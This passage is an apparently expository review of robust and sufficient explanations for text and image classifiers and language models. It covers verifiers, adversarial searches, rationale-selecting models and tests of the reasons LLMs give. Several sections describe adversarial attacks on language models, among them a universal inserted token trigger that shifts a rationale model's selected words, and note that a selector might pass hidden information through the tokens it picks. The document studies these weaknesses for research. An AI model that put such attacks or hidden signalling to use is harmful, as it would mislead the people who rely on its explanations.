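A verifier is unnecessary if there are few enough replacements to try them all. In the film review "A truly funny but uneven film", if each of the five words other than "funny" can stay or be replaced by one of three substitutes, testing {funny} takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs, which is feasible even with a large language model.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran seven language models on every input in three small datasets. One dataset described 1,920 people by age and education, and the models predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others described 1,600 houses and 1,936 patients by four features each.

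Mayne and colleagues used these predictions to test the models' own explanations, but the same predictions could also show whether a feature-based explanation is robust. For example, a person's education implies a prediction of high income if the model predicts high income for that education at every age in the dataset. Checking every one of those ages gives a result as strong as any verifier could give for them.

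The result might not hold for a differently worded question. When Mayne and colleagues tried 50 versions of the income prompt on Llama 3.3 70B, predictions were stable except in a narrow region where they switched between high and low. An explanation that depends on inputs in that region could be robust for one wording and fail for another. The test also assumes that the model gives the same answer each time. Mayne and colleagues set six of their seven models to choose the most probable token at every step, which makes repeated answers more consistent, but o3 doesn't allow this setting.

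### Searching for a replacement that fails

When there are too many combinations to try, a search can still show that an explanation isn't robust. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, using a BERT classifier and a review of the 1940 film *The Saint Takes Over*. The classifier labelled the original review positive with 100% confidence. Changing some people's names and replacing "1940" with "988" made it label the review negative with 80% confidence. The words that human annotators had marked as the reason for the positive label stayed the same, so this one altered review shows that those words don't imply the prediction.

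A search can also help choose the explanation. Hsieh and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that selects features according to how hard the remaining ones must be pushed to change the prediction. In the film review, suppose every omitted word moves the same fraction of the way from its original score to its lowest allowed score:

| Words kept | Fraction needed to change the prediction |
|---|---|
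| funny | 76% |
| funny, truly | 103% |
| funny, uneven | 117% |

A figure above 100% means no allowed replacement can change the prediction, so both two-word explanations are robust. The method would rank {funny, uneven} higher because it withstands the larger push.

These figures are exact only because the classifier adds up its scores. In a neural network, an attack finds one push that changes the prediction, but a smaller one might also work. If the smallest push that an attack found was 117% and the true minimum was 90%, the explanation would look robust but wouldn't be. A failed attack therefore proves only that the search found no counterexample. Attacks are harder still on models available only through an online service, because the attacker can't compute gradients.

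Li and colleagues also used replacements to make a classifier more robust. They added training examples that changed only words outside the marked reasons, such as names, places and numbers, and trained the classifier against small changes to the embeddings. Together, these methods reduced the success rate of strong attacks from 96% to 27%.

### Allowing some replacements to fail

Another option is to accept a few counterexamples and limit how common they are. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies sets of features that keep the prediction the same for at least a share δ of the inputs that agree on those features. This share is the same as an anchor's precision, but the paper computes it exactly instead of estimating it from samples. In one example, a decision tree has three features, and keeping the first and third guarantees the prediction.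 Keeping only the third leaves 16 possible inputs, 15 of which get the same prediction. That share is about 0.938, so the third feature alone is enough at δ = 0.93.

A successful test proves that the share of counterexamples is at most 1 − δ, but someone who wants to change the prediction can still search for one. The share also depends on the distribution of inputs. Izza and colleagues assume that the features are independent and that all their values are equally likely, but for a language model, most of the texts counted would then be random strings of words.

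Allowing exceptions also makes short explanations harder to find, because keeping an extra word can make an explanation worse. Suppose a classifier adds up the scores of two words, "funny" at 2 and "uneven" at −1, and predicts "positive" for totals above 0. "Funny" has three possible replacements that score 1, and "uneven" has three that score 0. If neither word is kept, 13 of the 16 combinations are positive, but keeping only "uneven" leaves four combinations, of which one is positive.

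This can make the deletion loop keep a word it doesn't need. At δ = 0.8, the loop first tries to free "funny" and fails, then frees "uneven" and returns {funny}. But the empty explanation also passes, since 13/16 is about 0.81. The loop would need a second pass to find it. In Izza and colleagues' experiments, explanations from which no single feature could be dropped were usually subset-minimal as well.

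Those experiments covered decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and some other models whose structure makes counting easy. For a large language model, one would have to estimate the share by sampling, as Anchors does. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million replacements would change the prediction takes about 3 million runs, and the prediction must stay the same in all of them.

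### Training a model to explain itself

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur train networks to output a set of features as an explanation with each prediction, rather than searching for one afterwards. Training penalises a network for changing its prediction when the other features are altered, and for selecting too many features. The other features can be set to a fixed baseline, sampled at random or changed adversarially, which correspond to the three meanings of "enough" described at the start.

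A network trained to give sufficient explanations produces each one in a single run, but the training doesn't guarantee that the explanation is sufficient. Good results on test data show that most of the explanations held against the replacements used in the test, but don't prove that the explanation of a new text is robust, even if training included adversarial changes. A verifier could check that explanation separately if the network were small enough. The training also changes the model, so this method can't explain the predictions of a language model that someone else has already trained and released.

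### Models that predict from selected words

Some models first select a few words or sentences and then make a prediction from those alone. One part of the model, the selector *R*, chooses the words, and another part, the predictor *C*, never sees the rest:

*M*(*x*) = *C*(*R*(*x*)).

This doesn't guarantee a robust explanation. The omitted words can't influence the predictor once the selection is fixed, but they can influence the selection, because the selector reads the whole text. Suppose it chooses "truly" and "funny" from the film review. If "dreadful" then replaces "uneven", the selector might choose "dreadful" instead, and the predictor could change its answer. The original selection is robust only if every allowed replacement leads to a selection that gives the same prediction.

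Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether these models are harder to mislead. They added a sentence to each text that resembled relevant evidence but did not change the correct answer. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a positive review of a beer's appearance. They compared an ordinary BERT model, which reads the full text, with two models that select first, VIB and SPECTRA. The table shows scores before and after the attack, averaged over adding the sentence at the beginning and at the end:

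| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Questions about passages (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Finding answers in text (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

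On four of the five tasks, the scores of the models that select first fell by less than the full-text model's. This overstates their robustness, because they often started with lower scores. After the attack, both clearly outscored the full-text model only on beer reviews, though VIB also did so on FEVER. On SQuAD, both still scored lower than the full-text model.

The hotel results show how an omitted part of a text can affect the prediction through the selector. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence calling a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected that adjective 98.5% of the time, although the task was to judge the hotel's cleanliness. In the beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the added sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first.

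Chen and colleagues trained the selector to ignore irrelevant text by inserting random Wikipedia sentences and penalising VIB for selecting them, which raised its accuracy on attacked FEVER texts from 82.6% to 87.0%. Training the selector to match evidence marked by people did not reliably help. It improved VIB's selections on ordinary texts but also made VIB select the sentences added by the attack more often.

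These attacks insert text, whereas the strict test keeps the selected words in place and replaces the others. The attacks show that a selection can stop determining the prediction when text is added, but they don't measure how often this happens when words are only replaced.

In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to change which words a model selects as its explanation without changing its prediction. They used the model's gradients to search for five groups of five tokens that could be inserted into any text in a dataset. When they added "yet coincidentally first as given" to one beer review, the model still predicted correctly but selected clearly wrong words. All five types of model they tested were vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples to make predictions more robust didn't significantly protect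 the selections.

Such an attack shows that an explanation is unstable, but the original selection might still be sufficient. More worryingly, some models shifted to selecting punctuation and other meaningless tokens, one of them in 57% of the affected beer reviews. Zhang and colleagues link this to a known training problem in which the predictor adapts to meaningless selections made by a poorly trained selector. If the predictor can get the right answer from commas, the selector may be passing on information through which commas it selects. The prediction would then depend on the selected tokens, as the design requires, but those tokens would tell a reader almost nothing about the reason for it.

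### Testing the reasons a language model gives

People can also ask a language model for its reasons and test the answer by changing the input. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) did this in *Necessary or Sufficient?* with Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning. They count these as eight models, although four are GPT-5.4 with different settings.

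In one task, the models read a client profile with 18 features, such as age and financial goals, and chose the best of 13 financial advisors. In the other, they rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, including jailbreak attempts and requests for illegal advice. Each task had 100 invented cases. The models were asked to rank the three features that most influenced their answer and to consider whether changing a feature would change the outcome.

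Pawar and colleagues scored each feature for necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how often the answer changed when they altered only that feature. Sufficiency is how often the answer stayed the same when they kept that feature and removed the others, but left the list of advisors or the ordinary request in place. They ran each altered input three times.

A high necessity score is informative about robust explanations, because these must include any feature whose replacement alone can change the answer. A low score is much less informative, because the three runs used the same altered input and a different replacement might have changed the answer. The sufficiency score is a version of the deletion test. It also considers one feature at a time, so a low score doesn't show that the three named features are insufficient together. A closer test of a robust explanation would keep all three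 unchanged and give the others many different values.

The models' rankings agreed only partly with these scores. The table shows the average rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for no relationship:

| Task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an advisor | 0.349 | 0.354 |
| Rating a prompt | 0.431 | 0.580 |

Models also left out influential features. When they chose an advisor, at least one feature they omitted scored higher than the weakest one they named in 57.6% of cases for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency. For prompts, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%. This is a strict test for the advisor task, because it compares the best of fifteen unnamed features with the worst of three named ones. On average, the three named features had a necessity score of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones. The models' lists were therefore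 about as good as lists made from the best features they left out.

More reasoning made GPT-5.4's choice of features better by the sufficiency measure. Without reasoning, it left out a more sufficient feature in 76% of advisor cases and 25% of prompt cases. At the highest reasoning level, these rates fell to 40% and 3%. Its ordering of the features it named did not improve consistently.

How necessary a feature appears depends on what replaces it. Pawar and colleagues compared strong and mild substitutions using Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. A strong substitution might move a client from the youngest age group to the oldest, while a mild one would move the client to the next group. In prompts, a strong substitution replaced a risky passage with one from a different category, while a mild one expressed the same kind of risk in other words. These are the average necessity scores for the feature that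 the models ranked first:

| Task | Strong substitution | Mild substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an advisor | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Rating a prompt | 0.706 | 0.311 |

With mild substitutions in the prompts, the features ranked first, second and third scored 0.311, 0.331 and 0.307, so the models' ranking no longer reflected differences in influence. The ratings still changed about 31% of the time, even though the category of risk stayed the same. Some of these changes may be small, since moving from 4 to 5 counts as a different answer, and some may be ordinary variation between runs. Either way, anyone who reports that a jailbreak attempt was necessary for a high rating needs to say what replaced it.

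Language models are also unreliable when they describe changes that would reverse their own predictions. Mayne and colleagues asked seven models for such changes, then looked up each model's actual prediction for the altered inputs. With no limit on the size of the change, 97% of the answers on the income data reversed the prediction, but the changes were often much larger than necessary. On house prices, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases to reach a prediction above $1.5 million.

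When asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually changed too little. Only 36% of their answers on the income data reversed it, and across all datasets they found a smallest change 15% of the time. Unclear boundaries don't explain these failures, because for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the changes that failed on the income data also failed under all 50 wordings of the prompt.

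## What do robust explanations reveal about a model?

Robust explanations can show whether a prediction depends on words that should not matter, such as the name of a film's director. La Malfa and colleagues call these words protected. Following Darwiche and Hirth, they count a prediction as biased if it can change when only protected words are replaced with words from their replacement sets.

### Testing for dependence on a name

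La Malfa and colleagues prove that a prediction is biased exactly when every robust explanation contains at least one protected word. To test for bias, they search for a robust explanation that excludes the protected words and report a bias if no such explanation exists.

Their proof implies that a single verifier check can decide whether a prediction is biased. Adding words never makes a robust explanation fail, so if any robust explanation contains no protected words, the set of all unprotected words must also be robust. The verifier can therefore fix every unprotected word, let all the protected words vary together, and look for a counterexample. The prediction is biased if the verifier finds one, and is not biased for those words and replacement sets if it proves there is none.

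In the review "A truly funny but uneven film", the prediction stays positive as long as the largest score drops that the replaced words can cause sum to less than 1.7. If "film" is the only protected word, the prediction is not biased, because replacing "film" lowers the score by at most 0.40. But "film" still appears in the subset-minimal explanation {funny, but, film}, so finding a protected word in one explanation doesn't prove a bias. If "truly", "uneven" and "film" are all protected, their largest drops sum to 1.80 and the prediction is biased, although it would not be if only two of the three were protected.

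La Malfa and colleagues found biased predictions in a network that reads ten words and has an accuracy of 80%. For the text beginning "Austin Powers in Goldmember has the right stuff for silly", the replacement set for each word was a box around its 27 nearest neighbours. For the one beginning "Star/producer Salma Hayek and director Julie Taymor have infused Frida", the box was around 375 neighbours. In both cases, every robust explanation included the proper names. They also tested "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", letting each embedding move by up to ε = 0.05. Their explanation contained seven of the ten words, and every robust explanation included "Derrida".

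Whether a prediction counts as biased depends on *k*, the number of nearest neighbours each box encloses. A prediction that is biased at *k* = 27 is also biased at every larger *k*, because the larger boxes contain the same counterexamples, but one that passes at 27 may fail at 375. The 375 nearest neighbours of "Salma" probably include many words that aren't names, and the box around them also contains points that match no word. A counterexample that replaces a name with an insult doesn't show that the network favours one director over another.

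A more direct test would replace names only with other names and run the classifier on every combination. With 375 alternatives per name, this takes 376 runs for one name and 141,376 for two, which is easy for networks this small. The result would still apply only to one review and to the words someone chose to protect.

### Diagnosing misclassified texts

One network with 82% accuracy missed the double negation in "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" and classified the review as negative. La Malfa and colleagues computed a robust explanation with *k* = 8 and highlighted its polarised words, those with strong positive or negative associations. They conclude that the network used "not" as evidence of a negative review. They also blame oversensitivity to polarised words for a negative prediction on the tweet "Morning!! Beautiful isn't it! What you got planned for today?"

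The explanation proves that its words are enough to keep the prediction negative, but it doesn't show what each word contributes. A network that handled the double negation correctly might need the same words for a positive prediction. Deleting "not" would help to show how this network treats the phrase. The score should become less negative if the network simply counts "not" and "dreadful" as two negative words, but more negative if it partly accounts for the negation.

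Explanations can also suggest that a network is weak even when its predictions are right. La Malfa and colleagues report that explanations for less accurate networks sometimes included seemingly irrelevant words such as "film" and "and", while those for better networks made more sense. They illustrate this with a few texts but do not measure it.

### Explanation size as a warning sign

Wu and colleagues found that VERIX+ gives larger explanations when a prediction is wrong. They compared two small networks for handwritten digits, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the network. They also tested both networks on attacked images, which they made by altering digits to mislead a third network. The table shows the average number of pixels in an explanation at ε = 5%, excluding empty explanations:

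| Training | Images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | original | 177 | 399 |
| Ordinary | attacked | 466 | 562 |
| Adversarial | original | 128 | 311 |
| Adversarial | attacked | 299 | 536 |

This pattern makes sense if wrong predictions tend to have only a small lead over another class. Small changes to a few pixels can then put the other class ahead, so the explanation has to keep more pixels fixed. However, the ordinary network's explanations were larger for correct predictions on attacked images than for wrong predictions on original ones. A large explanation is therefore a reason to look more closely at a prediction, but it doesn't identify the problem.

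To test whether explanation size can help detect errors, Wu and colleagues collected 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions each for digits and traffic signs. They describe size as competitive with their baseline, the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its predicted class. For each task, they then trained a simple classifier to detect errors from both measures, using 700 of the predictions. On the other 300, it was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the classifier used both measures, these results don't show how much size improves on confidence alone.

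Errors are also much rarer in practice than in these samples. Suppose a network is right 94% of the time, and a detector correctly identifies 82% of the network's errors and 82% of its correct predictions. Out of 1,000 predictions, the detector would flag about 49 errors and 169 correct predictions, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged predictions would be errors.

Explanation size worked better for detecting images unlike the training data. Wu and colleagues gave a convolutional network trained on digits 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs. They cropped the photographs and signs to the size of the digit images and converted them to greyscale. A randomly chosen photograph had a 93% probability of having a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit, and a randomly chosen traffic sign had a 98% probability. Both figures were better than those obtained using the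 network's confidence instead of explanation size.

Computing the confidence takes a single run of the network, while VERIX+ took an average of 42 seconds per digit for a network of this type. The extra computation might be worthwhile for a few important decisions, but hardly for every image from a camera.

The table also shows smaller explanations after adversarial training. The share of correctly classified original images with an empty explanation rose from 4% to 52%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned which pixels contain the key information. A simpler reading is that training had made its predictions harder to change, so more pixels could vary without affecting them. The network might still rely on the same parts of the image.

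### Which parts of the runway matter

VERIX explanations of the aircraft-taxiing network can be compared with what the network should be using. The network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the right wing. A preprocessing step removes the sky and the aircraft's nose from each image and reduces the rest to a 27 × 54 greyscale image. In the six examples Wu and colleagues show, the estimates are within about 20 centimetres of the true distance.

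The explanations focus on the painted lines, which is reassuring because a focus on the grass could mean that the network had learned an accidental feature of the training images. Some explanations also include the empty area at the bottom middle, possibly because the missing centreline is itself informative. One could test this by adding a painted line there and checking how the estimate changes.

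Their other suggestion, that modest changes in the weather would not compromise taxiing, doesn't follow from the brightness changes of up to 5% that the explanations allow. The guarantee requires the pixels in the explanation to stay fixed, but a change in the weather would alter the painted lines too. If the verifier settled every check, an explanation that isn't empty proves that some change of at most 5% moves the estimate outside the accepted tolerance. An even change in brightness might still be harmless, but these explanations don't show that it is.

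### Explanations against one rival class

VERIX explanations guard against a change to any other class, although some mistakes are much more dangerous than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign. The class closest to replacing "stop" is "no passing", but mistaking the sign for "60 kph" would be far worse. The paper's method, ViTaX, lets the user choose which rival class to examine.

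ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly small changes to them affect the rival's score. It then finds the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can all vary by up to ε without the rival overtaking the original class. The guarantee is the reverse of a robust explanation's, because the named pixels vary and the others stay fixed. It also does not rule out a third class overtaking the original.

In the film review, if every word's largest fall were half as large, {funny} would be a robust explanation, because the worst replacements of the other words would lower the total by only 1.125. If ViTaX ranked the words by these halved falls, it would instead return {funny, uneven}, because replacing both would lower the total by at most 1.65, while replacing "truly" as well could change the prediction. With the original falls, ViTaX would return the empty set, because replacing "funny" alone could change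 the prediction.

For a "straight ahead" sign, ViTaX highlighted the side of the arrow where the head of a left or right arrow would appear, depending on which sign was the rival class. Wang and colleagues also compared ViTaX with VERIX on 100 digits and 100 traffic signs. They kept the highlighted pixels and replaced the others with pixels from images of the rival class. The last column shows how often the prediction did not switch to the rival.

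| Images | Method | Pixels named | Time | No switch to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ViTaX | 121 | 12 s | 97% |
| Digits | VERIX | 472 | 700 s | 99% |
| Traffic signs | ViTaX | 31 | 47 s | 70% |
| Traffic signs | VERIX | 765 | 1,536 s | 93% |

ViTaX is much faster, but its pixel counts aren't comparable with VERIX's. A short VERIX explanation means many pixels can vary safely, whereas a short ViTaX list means few of the most sensitive pixels can vary safely. Wang and colleagues treat shorter lists as better, although they also say an empty one is a sign of fragility. An imprecise verifier can also shorten a list. In one of their tests, lists averaged 130 pixels with an exact verifier and 111 with an approximate one.

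The 70% result for traffic signs shows that the pixels ViTaX selects often aren't enough to prevent the dangerous mistake. A robust explanation could also be limited to one rival class, by checking only that "60 kph" never scores higher than "stop". The smallest such explanation would never be larger than one that covers every class, and keeping its pixels fixed would prevent the chosen mistake however the other pixels changed within the bound.

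### Sufficiency and mechanism

A robust explanation depends only on which predictions a network makes, not on how it computes them. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same robust explanations, even if one adds up a score for each word and the other looks up whole phrases in a table. Knowing that "funny" and "truly" are sufficient for the prediction therefore doesn't reveal whether the network treats them separately or responds to the pair. That would require examining the network's internal computations.

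A robust explanation for one text may not hold for other texts that contain the same words. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which every input that contains the selected part must get the same prediction. If "great" is a complete positive review and "not great" is a negative one, no phrase from the first review can meet this standard, because the second contains all of it. The paper proves that such explanations exist for every input only if no input is contained in another with a different label.

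This condition failed on nine of the ten datasets they examined, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment. No classifier that reproduces the labels in any of those nine datasets can have sufficient explanations of this kind for every input. The robust explanations of La Malfa and colleagues avoid this problem because they keep words in fixed positions in a text of fixed length, but this also means they don't cover the effect of inserting a word such as "not".

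Weinbauer and colleagues also show that explanations that pass the deletion test always exist but can be uninformative about the classifier. Passing a sufficiency test is informative only if the explanation could have failed it.

### Can people use these explanations?

The main objection to robust explanations is that a person may learn very little from a correct set of several hundred scattered pixels. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) says size is crucial to whether sufficient explanations help, and notes that allowing some exceptions can make them smaller. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites cognitive science research showing that people generally prefer short explanations. It argues that explanations based on what is necessary for an outcome suit people better than those based on what is sufficient, because there are usually fewer of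 them and they are shorter.

One reply is that an explanation's size and strangeness are themselves facts about the model. The results on error detection support this for size, which a program can measure by counting pixels, without anyone interpreting them. But size also depends on ε, the verifier and the order in which the method tests the pixels, so comparing sizes is meaningful only if these stay the same.

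Unexpected pixels, such as ones in the background, are harder to interpret. If the verifier found a counterexample for such a pixel, the network responds to that pixel under some allowed change. But another equally valid explanation might omit it, so it may not be essential. A person would probably learn more from looking at the counterexample and repeating the search in a different order than from the list of pixels alone.

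No published study appears to have tested whether verified robust explanations help people understand a model or make better decisions. Wu and colleagues leave usefulness to humans for future work. The closest evidence comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who gave anchors to 26 students, but those anchors had no worst-case guarantee. A direct test could ask people to predict how a network will classify altered images, giving some of them a robust explanation and others only the network's confidence.
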